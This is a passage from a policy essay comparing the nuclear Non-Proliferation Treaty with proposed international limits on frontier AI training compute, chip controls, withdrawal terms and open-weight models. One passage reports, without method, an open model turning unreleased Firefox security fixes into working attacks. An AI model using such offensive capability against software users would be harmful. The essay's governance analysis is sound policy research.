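Singh had demanded universal disarmament or equal security for all, but India settled for a change that applied only to itself. The treaty's 1967 cutoff date did not change, and Article VI became no stronger. India also changed its own behaviour. In 2005 and 2006, while Congress was considering the American agreement, India voted with the United States against Iran at the IAEA's board. It promised to follow guidelines it had long attacked as a regime of technology denial, and it has stayed out of the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

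Critics of the waiver argued that it rewarded India for refusing to sign the treaty and was unfair to the states that had signed. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". WILPF, a women's peace organization, accused the United States of strong-arming the six governments that had objected. South Africa had dismantled its bombs, and Brazil, which had criticized the treaty as harshly as India in 1968, finally joined in September 1998, four months after India's tests. Both countries accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, yet India could now buy the same fuel while keeping its weapons and eight reactors closed to inspectors.

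The waiver also weakened the members' bargaining position. Access to civil technology was the main thing they had received for giving up the bomb, and it became a weaker inducement once a state could have it without giving up its weapons. Members can point to India when Western governments ask them to accept stricter inspections, but they cannot easily threaten to copy it, because India had never promised to abstain and a member would first have to leave the treaty.

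States without nuclear weapons could have blocked the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver for India. The group decides by consensus, so each of the six states that resisted the waiver had a veto. They held out through one meeting in Vienna and most of another, but gained only a restatement of promises India had already made. In 2011 the group restored a small part of the restriction by making NPT membership a condition for buying enrichment and plutonium-separation technology, which excluded India without naming it.

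Still, refusing to join the treaty was not enough to win a waiver, since Pakistan also refused and got none. India had a large and growing economy, a better record on exports and, above all, an American president who wanted it as a partner against China. It had also gone without most nuclear trade for 34 years before the waiver. No member has left the treaty since India got its waiver in 2008, and one hoping to follow the same route would have to leave, withstand the response, build a weapon and then wait for a great power to need it as a partner.

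## What a two-tier regime for frontier AI would look like

No treaty limits who may develop frontier AI, so no state has yet signed away a right to build it. Some laws do apply to large models, such as the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on companies that sell the largest ones in Europe but doesn't reserve them for particular countries. In July 2026 Finke described efforts towards an international agreement as still at a very early stage, but researchers have drafted several schemes. Meanwhile, governments and companies have created tiers of their own by deciding who can buy the best chips and use the best models.

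### Who could build what

Most proposals regulate training compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI model, usually measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). More compute has generally produced more capable models, and large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to find and count than software. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

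The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe, which they think could take decades. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

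The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²⁴ FLOP a little under three years from now. A fixed limit on compute would therefore allow more capable models every year unless the research stopped too.

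Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the NPT's, but their agreement would divide states differently. The United States and China would be under the same limit as everyone else. Their privilege would be running the agreement as the first members of its Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. States that stayed out could not have AI chips or the means to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually act to disrupt the project.

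The plan would also create a less obvious inequality, because the limit would apply to new training and existing models could stay in use. American and Chinese companies would keep the large models they had already trained, much as the 1967 date let five states keep their bombs. The American lead would probably shrink, since everyone could train up to the same limit, and Scher and colleagues count its loss as a drawback of their plan. Some models above the limit, including China's DeepSeek-R1, are also free to download. But the leading American companies don't offer their best models for download, and a newcomer could not lawfully use as much compute to train an equal model.

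Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar members from exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that did not meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The agreement would start with a registry of chips, then add audits of who holds them, along with security features on the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the scheme only in the last phase.

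Any state could in principle enter Belfield's upper tier by regulating its developers well enough, but a few governments would control entry in practice, because the companies that make the chips and chipmaking equipment are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would do the frontier training runs, and he thinks the agency would more likely begin without China. If all this happened, most states could import chips but would have no part in building the most capable models.

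Belfield admits that people may criticize his scheme as unfair in the same way as the NPT, and that large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. He replies that American export controls, which both American parties support, already divide the world, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded states a way in. This defence is reasonable as long as the alternative is export controls, but the controls have changed several times since he wrote, and a state that expects them to loosen has less reason to accept permanent inspections.

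*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a temporary halt to training above a compute ceiling. Chips could have a built-in limit on computation or need a licence to keep working, and large clusters could shut down automatically if they exceeded the ceiling. Governments would also track chips, check buyers and limit production. Whoever issued the licences could stop chips from working, whereas IAEA inspectors can report a reactor but have never had the power to switch it off.

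Finke's is the newest of the four. He assumes that NATO's members and China sign a limit on training compute and press other states to join. The table compares the main terms.

| Proposal | Who may develop | What the others give up | What they receive | Exit, review and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Nobody above 10²⁴ FLOP; members may train smaller models, with approval above 10²² | Large training runs and some research; non-members also lose access to AI chips | Supervised use of chips and existing AI, and possibly security benefits | No fixed end; limits can change, and lift once AI development is judged safe |
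| Belfield | States that meet the agency's safeguards, perhaps through a joint project of the US and its allies | Freedom from oversight, or else large imports of the best chips | Chips, and a share in research and benefits through the agency | States can regain access if they come into compliance |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Nobody above a compute ceiling | Unrestricted use and purchase of AI chips | Protection from dangerous training runs | Temporary halt; an expert panel regularly revises the ceiling |
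| Finke | Nobody above a compute limit | Training above the limit | Protection from the risks of more powerful AI | Five years, with possible extension; withdrawal on four months' notice |

Three of the four would apply the same ceiling to every member, but the institutions that set the ceiling and check compliance could still introduce inequality. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, found that earlier security agreements often gave extra power to the states with the most advanced technology. The IAEA, for example, guarantees 13 of the 35 seats on its board to states with advanced nuclear programmes. They expect that an AI institution would also have to recognize the leading AI powers, and suggest sharing safe applications to persuade other states to join. The NPT's Article IV made a similar offer, but the suppliers later held back the most sensitive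 technology.

### Tiers that exist without a treaty

The United States came closest to an official list of tiers in January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, when the Commerce Department published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 allies could buy them almost freely. Some two dozen countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could not buy them at all. Every other country was limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips over about three years. A government could double its limit by agreeing to American security terms, and a company that passed American checks could buy many more chips. The rule also required a licence to send the largest unpublished models abroad, with exemptions for the closest allies.

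The rule had little effect because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of it was due to apply, that it would be withdrawn. Officials said it was too bureaucratic and would damage relations with dozens of countries. They promised a replacement, but at first they mainly made separate deals. That same week, Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and announced plans for very large data centres there, and in November 2025 Washington approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips to a company in each country. The middle countries now had neither a published limit nor a published route to more chips, and their access depended on what each could offer Washington.

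The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip controls on China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. But on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Remote access lets a company that can't import chips rent time on them in another country. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* attributes the new curbs to divisions within the American administration. An excluded state can't tell how long any of these rules will last, so it is hard to decide what to offer for an exemption.

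Companies also decide who can use their strongest models. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations first, and said it would limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Google began with a restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon later that month. The companies were choosing among customers, so a hospital in an allied country could be excluded while a bank in the same city had access. Nationality matters too. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies that are mostly Chinese-owned. The states shut out in this way had no vote on the decision and no treaty clause they could invoke.

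### Which states are excluded, and what they say

By most measures, only the United States and China are at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American developers paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would need a couple of years to do so. A treaty written now would therefore probably put nearly every other state in the lower tier, including rich American allies. China's place would depend on who wrote the treaty. Scher and colleagues' scheme would make it a founding power, but the American export system puts it in the bottom group.

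The January 2025 rule showed how some of these states would react. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, while Poland, Portugal, Austria and others were in the middle one. Two European commissioners expressed concern the same day and argued that selling chips to the whole union without limits was in America's own economic and security interest. Poland, a NATO ally that spends heavily on American weapons, protested too. The commissioners and Poland objected more to where the rule drew the line between the groups than to the line itself, and said little on behalf of other countries in the middle group, such as India and Brazil.

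China objects to the controls themselves. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rules, and The Straits Times reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has exports it could withhold, because it produces most of the world's rare earths and several other minerals that chipmakers and arms companies need. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. Few other excluded states could make a comparable threat.

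Developing countries have mostly asked for access to AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping them build AI capacity, and more than 140 states co-sponsored it. They have had little reason to discuss a ban, since no government has formally proposed one to them. But the resolution suggests they would want a treaty to include something like Article IV, and they have seen how little Article IV guaranteed.

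### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two leading AI powers have begun to talk about AI without involving other countries. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling serious AI incidents. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share.

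Neither government agreed to limit development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not share technology with China, because the United States was ahead by at least a year. Finke cites an estimate that puts the lead at about seven months. Either way, Trump's reason for not wanting an agreement would weaken if the lead shrank.

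Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the clearest result, an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new promise is broader if both governments understand it as Bessent does.

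BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, reports a wider agreement on safety, but this may be the promise about military decisions under another name. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

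So far the talks have produced a promise about how armies use AI and a plan for a hotline, neither of which sets rules on who may build AI. The talks are more like the early contacts between Washington and Moscow, which set up a hotline in 1963, than the talks of 1966 and 1967, in which the superpowers wrote the rules for everyone else. But Scher and colleagues would put these same two governments, the United States and China, in charge, and other states have no seat in the dialogue. If the dialogue turned to limits on development, those states would probably see a text late, as most states did in August 1967.

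### Whether AI is enough like nuclear weapons

Many writers think nuclear treaties are a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear treaties, and collects the objections and the replies to them.

One objection is that private companies develop AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. Belfield answers that only five to ten companies matter, and that they depend on very few suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. A government could regulate so few companies if it wanted to, but they would be powerful opponents. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, and the United States rejected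 a proposed system for the same reason. AI companies also have trade secrets to protect, and a limit on training would restrict their main product.

The ease of copying software is a harder objection to answer. An inspector can weigh uranium, but a trained model is a file, and once someone has published or stolen it, nobody can get every copy back. Hatz notes that even supporters of controlling chips concede that nuclear material can't be copied this way, and that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. Supporters reply that governments should control training so that the dangerous file never exists. This works for future models but not for existing ones. Pakistan got European centrifuge designs in the 1970s and then spent years building the machines, whereas a state with a copied model would only need enough chips to run it.

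Critics also point out that nobody agrees on where the danger begins. The NPT could define its upper tier by a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that compute is only an indirect measure of risk, but prefer it because tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Nuclear inspections also rely on an indirect measure. The IAEA plans them around a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, though some physicists have long argued that a bomb needs less. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. An AI agreement would have to keep changing its threshold, and each change would reopen the argument about who was above it.

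Nuclear diplomacy was also slow. The IAEA had existed for more than a decade before it had a standard inspection agreement under the NPT. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages, which is how arms control has usually worked. But they also warn that delay makes chips harder to track and the agreement harder to enforce.

Hatz responds to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because failed nuclear policies also offer lessons. The example she discusses most is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead and refused. In a study she reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one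 country's advantage. They argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The great powers have no comparable shared view of AI yet.

If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on limits while one of them thinks it is winning, and a treaty becomes more likely as they draw level. Such a treaty would not necessarily help other countries, as the superpowers' agreement in 1967 showed. Hatz reports a similar worry that AI proposals relying on a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality. One alternative in her review, called "NPT+", would let advanced AI spread to more countries under agreed rules on its use, and would share the benefits. It would need less intrusive inspection, but would give more governments the technology that the other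 proposals try to contain.

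## Leaving or staying out of an AI regime

North Korea could leave the NPT and build bombs because it mined its own uranium and had built its own reactor. A state that left an AI agreement, or refused to join one, would depend far more on foreign suppliers, since only a handful of companies can make the best chips. It would also have to decide whether starting late was worthwhile. A few dozen warheads can protect a small country from a much larger one, but it is unclear whether a weaker AI system would protect a state from a rival with a more advanced one.

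### What a state would need

Developing a frontier model takes advanced chips, electricity, data centres and skilled people. A state can skip much of this if it gets hold of a model's weights, the file of numbers that a training run produces.

| Requirement | Who controls it now | What a state would keep after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | American designers, a Taiwanese manufacturer and South Korean memory makers | Chips already installed, unless the maker can disable them |
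| Electricity | Each state | All of it, though the largest data centres need as much as a big nuclear reactor produces |
| Data centres | Mostly American companies | The buildings on its own soil |
| Skilled people | Mostly American and Chinese employers | Those willing to stay |
| Model weights | The companies that trained the models | Every copy already downloaded |

Chips are the hardest item to replace. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. TSMC's US expansion began operating in 2025, but the technology and know-how remain concentrated in the company, according to *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, an article about the report in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación. The fast memory that AI chips need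 comes from South Korean makers such as SK Hynix and Samsung.

China has spent heavily on making its own chips and is still far behind. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory its share could be around 1% by 2028. Other states would have to buy their chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute, because new factories take years to build. A newcomer would therefore struggle to get large numbers of chips even if nobody tried to stop it.

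Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving 18% for everyone else. It also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their chips are in other countries. Those countries' governments could seize the chips, as governments have seized foreign oil fields, but they would lose the owners' engineers, spare parts and software updates.

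A state can also smuggle chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one of Nvidia's H100 chips). Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute. The range is wide because smugglers hide their shipments. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates China's total at about 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. If outsiders know China's stock this poorly, an AI agency would have trouble working out how many chips a smaller state had hidden.

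The number of chips a state needs depends on how good a model it wants. In training, an H100 does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, about 6,000 of them could do a run the size of GPT-4's in roughly 100 days, using about 8 megawatts, no more than a large factory uses. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, would need about 145,000 chips to finish in the same time. These estimates leave out experiments and failed runs, which use a lot of compute. Still, China's smuggled chips would cover the smaller run about a hundred times over.

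A state can get skilled AI researchers more easily than chips. Chinese researchers wrote 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, so American control of hardware has not stopped others from learning how to build models. A single engineer can also take a lot of knowledge across a border, as A. Q. Khan did with centrifuge designs.

But chips lose value in a way that plutonium doesn't. North Korea could still use the plutonium it separated decades ago. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If that continued, a country that held 1% of the total and could buy no more chips would hold less than 0.1% two years later. A state planning to leave would therefore do best to stockpile chips and then leave quickly.

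### Four months, twelve months or no exit

Finke's proposal, in which NATO's members and China agree to limit training compute, lets a member withdraw on four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the time it takes to build a data centre. He reasons that if a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it.

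The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest anyone has built a frontier facility is about four months. Finke uses the shorter time as the notice period for leaving. If a member gave notice on the day the outsider broke ground, it would be free to train larger models at about the time the outsider could first switch on its chips.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, most of which Finke states. It assumes that the outsider already has the chips, that the members can neither stop it from getting more nor see the build-up coming, and that construction doesn't get any faster, although it might if the limit fell so low that a small building was enough. Members would probably notice the site some weeks late, which is a reason for a shorter notice period. But the outsider would still have to train its model after the building was finished,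 which takes weeks or months, so four months seems about right for the case he describes. The members would have far more time if the outsider had yet to buy its chips.

The NPT's notice period gives the remaining members and the Security Council time to respond to a state's withdrawal, while Finke's protects the departing state against a rival that never joined. These purposes conflict because the remaining members want a long notice period and a state that fears falling behind wants a short one.

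Scher and colleagues design their withdrawal rules to protect the remaining members. Their draft would require 12 months' notice, as the Outer Space Treaty does, and the departing state would have to spend those months helping the others certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI afterwards. A state that leaves gives up the right to AI infrastructure. If it later does anything the agreement counts as dangerous, the members can act against it as they would against any other outsider. Scher and colleagues also suggest placing key data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them if their owner withdrew.

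This is much harsher than anything in the NPT. A state that leaves the NPT is free of its promise not to build a bomb unless the Security Council decides otherwise, whereas a state that left this agreement would lose its vote and its chips and remain under the same limit. The European Union wanted something milder for the NPT in 2005 and couldn't get it, largely because states without nuclear weapons didn't want to lose their right to leave. They had the advantage of already holding that right. No state would have it yet under a new agreement, so the drafters could leave it out.

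Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He points to the trouble that withdrawals caused under the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which nobody could leave for about 14 years. The naval example is weaker than it looks, because the rule delayed Japan's exit without removing its wish to leave. Japan gave its two years' notice in December 1934 and was free at the end of 1936, the earliest date the treaty allowed.

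Leaving out a withdrawal clause wouldn't completely prevent states from leaving either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't normally withdraw from a treaty that says nothing about withdrawal, but a fundamental change of circumstances can release it. Finke thinks such a change would probably include an outsider gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and negotiators who had left out the clause because they thought no outsider could catch up would have trouble claiming they hadn't considered the possibility.

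The larger objection is that Finke's clause serves the upper tier, by letting members at the frontier respond to a newcomer. A member far from the frontier might want to leave because the leaders had kept the benefits to themselves or had stopped keeping their own promises. Those grievances would be just as likely if no outsider could catch up. Such a member would also get little from the four months. Its neighbours would know that it had no chips and would need years to get them, so they would feel no pressure to make an offer. North Korea's notice in 1993 worked because Washington thought a bomb might be close.

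### Copying what others have trained

A state could download a model instead of training one. Companies publish the weights of some strong models, and anyone with enough chips can run and adapt them. These open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent to the spread of centrifuge designs from Pakistan, except that publishing weights is legal in most places and a downloaded model works immediately.

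The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index that combines many tests, and gives the date when a closed model first scored as well as each open one. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind on release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

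Other measurements give similar figures for general ability and a longer lag for hacking:

| Measurement | Date | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | 3 months (Chinese), 6 months (American) |

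Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag of open-weight models in hacking at six to seven months. Hacking is the capability that matters most to governments, and a lag that short is not much comfort. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

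All these lags are between open models and publicly available closed models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it with the tests in mind. The true gap is therefore probably wider than three or four months, but it would have to be several times wider to give much protection.

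Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less compute than it used to. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 scored 148, about level with Grok 4. Its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, roughly a ninetieth of the speculative 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. GPT-4 is a safer comparison because its compute is better known, and Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher with a little over a quarter of that compute. By the same rough calculation as before, about 1,700 H100s could have done Kimi K2.5's final training run in 100 days. They would have cost a little over $50 million at 2025 prices, which most governments could afford.

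Training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as much compute as the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose would allow. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, an equally good model could be trained within the ceiling by about autumn 2027.

States cannot count on staying only three months behind indefinitely, though, because followers get part of their speed from the leaders, for instance through distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, in the Japanese trade press, reports that in July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this improperly, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. The industry objected, and by the end of that week 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting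 open models. How much Moonshot and the others owe to distillation is in dispute, but a follower that learned from nobody would certainly be slower.

The supply of open models also depends on a small number of publishers. Almost all the largest and best ones in 2026 came from China, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk cited in @IT. That helps excluded states as long as Beijing and Washington are competing, much as the Soviet Union supplied India after Canada stopped. If the two governments agreed on a limit, they would presumably stop their companies from publishing models above it. Some companies are already sharing their models less freely. Meta's newest flagship line is closed, Moonshot has tightened its licence, and according to RedMonk the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights is growing, more for commercial reasons than for safety.

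In that case, a state outside the agreement would keep the models it had already downloaded and could adapt them. Those models would be close to the frontier at the time the agreement was signed, and the upper-tier states could not take them back.

### An advantage that levels off

A state can gain from acquiring nuclear weapons late because most of their value comes from the first few that are sure to reach their targets. In the 1960s, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching Soviet cities would kill about 30% of the population and destroy about three quarters of the country's industry. Another 400 would have cost as much as the first 400 but raised those figures only to about 39% and 77%.

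For the same reason, China relied for decades on a few hundred warheads against thousands of American ones. North Korea, with about 50, is safer from invasion than it would be with none. A state is in danger while it is building an arsenal, and a small arsenal deters only if some of it would survive an attack and get past missile defences. But once a latecomer has such an arsenal, a superpower can't cancel the benefit by building more warheads. This is much of the reason a threat to leave the NPT is taken seriously.

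It is less clear what a state would gain by catching up partway in AI. Some benefits level off, since a model good enough to run a hospital's records or plan a harvest is just as useful when a better one exists elsewhere. Most states would join or leave an agreement with such uses in mind. For security, how a state compares with its rivals matters more. If its systems find software flaws six months later than an enemy's, the enemy will already have exploited or patched the most valuable ones.

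### An advantage that compounds

The strongest argument that an AI lead would grow is that AI can help make better AI. The leading companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, whereas nuclear weapons can't be used to design better ones.

A simple model shows when this would matter. In it, S = Rʳ, where S is the efficiency of AI software, R is all the research effort so far, and r measures how strongly research effort raises efficiency. Once AI systems do most of the research, R grows at a rate proportional to S, and therefore to Rʳ. If r is 2, each doubling of R takes half as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is ½, each takes about 40% longer than the last.

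Suppose two developers follow the same path, but one starts a year after the other. If r is ½, the leader has twice the follower's software efficiency two years after the leader starts, but only 11% more after ten, so the lead fades much as a nuclear lead does. If r is 1, the ratio between them never changes. If r is above 1, the ratio keeps growing, and in the model it becomes infinite in a finite time. No real process does that, but the gap could become so large before something stopped it that the follower could not catch up.

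Money and chips could have the same effect even if r is low. Better models earn more, and their owners can spend the income on compute. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A state can also fall further behind each year while improving its own chips. Huawei's output, for example, is projected to fall relative to Nvidia's, from 4% to 1%.

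A compounding lead in AI could also undo the protection that nuclear weapons give. A state with a long enough lead might learn to find its rivals' submarines and mobile missiles, or to disable the systems that control them. Small nuclear arsenals would then no longer reliably deter an attack. Nobody has shown that AI can do this, but a government deciding whether to accept permanent exclusion from the technology would have to take the possibility seriously.

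### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Estimates of r from past progress in several fields of software fall on both sides of 1. The simple model also leaves out compute. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a test on a large model takes many chips. If more thinking can make up for less compute, a company with millions of AI researchers could get by with few experiments. If it can't, the researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

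In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research staff and compute substitute for each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One of their models found that they substitute easily. The other, which accounted for experiments having to grow with the size of the leading models, found that they hardly substitute at all. The same data are thus consistent with AI research that accelerates itself and with research that stalls for lack of chips.

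If compute is the bottleneck, the speed of the feedback depends on how fast factories can make chips. CNAS finds that new chip capacity takes years to add, which suggests a slow loop, at least for now. The leading developers have increased their compute faster than chip production allows by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, and that this can continue for a while because others still hold many chips. Within a few years they may use so much of the total that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Speeding up production would be very hard because the industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

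Public model scores offer a more direct test, because the best models should improve at an accelerating rate if AI research is strongly speeding itself up. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the best models gained about 24 points on Epoch AI's index, or 0.8 a month. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, they gained about 9 more, or 1.1 a month. That is about a third faster, but a steep rise in spending on compute over the same years could account for all of the increase. An explosion would bring a much sharper acceleration. The test is crude, since nobody knows how much capability a point represents at different levels of the index, and it covers only released models.

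Open-weight models have stayed three or four months behind the leading models since 2025, which shows that the leaders have not shut followers out. But if progress is accelerating, a follower on the same path would stay three months behind even as the gap in ability widened. A government can use the lag to estimate how soon it could have today's best model, but not how much better the leaders' models will be by then.

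Leaks also limit compounding. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord of the wartime atomic bomb project, where Soviet spies got key ideas out despite extreme security. Ord concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind a secretive leader for the same reason. His argument is persuasive for ideas, which are easy to steal, but less so for a lead that rests on owning most of the world's chips. Even in the atomic case, the Soviet Union had the plans early and still needed four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb.

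The evidence so far suggests that a lead persists but does not visibly compound. But most of that evidence comes from models that people designed with AI's help, and the companies are handing more of the work to AI. A government that had to choose now would have to guess the value of r.

### What an outsider could threaten

How r affects the bargaining power of excluded states depends on what the agreement stops. Suppose the upper tier goes on developing AI while everyone else abstains, as the nuclear-weapon states went on building bombs. If the lead compounds, a state that leaves after ten years gets nothing worth having, and everyone knows it. Its threat to leave is therefore strongest at signing and weakens every year. A state that expected this would bargain hard before joining, as West Germany did in 1967, or stay out altogether.

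An outsider has more influence if the agreement stops the leaders too, as both Finke and Scher et al. propose. Because the members would not be advancing, an outsider with enough chips could catch up and pass them, especially if r is high. No state that left the NPT could hope to overtake the United States. Under a limit on everyone, a fairly small project could force the leading powers to choose between ending the agreement, paying the outsider to stop and attacking its data centres. The Gulf states, which have money, energy and American permission to buy tens of thousands of chips, are better placed to become that outsider than most countries with more engineers.

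Satellites can follow the construction of a gigawatt data center for the whole year it takes, so a state outside the regime could not build one in secret. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let members disrupt the construction, and the state would be as exposed to attack as Iran was in 2025. A few thousand chips in an ordinary building would be much easier to hide, and they become more useful each year as training costs fall.

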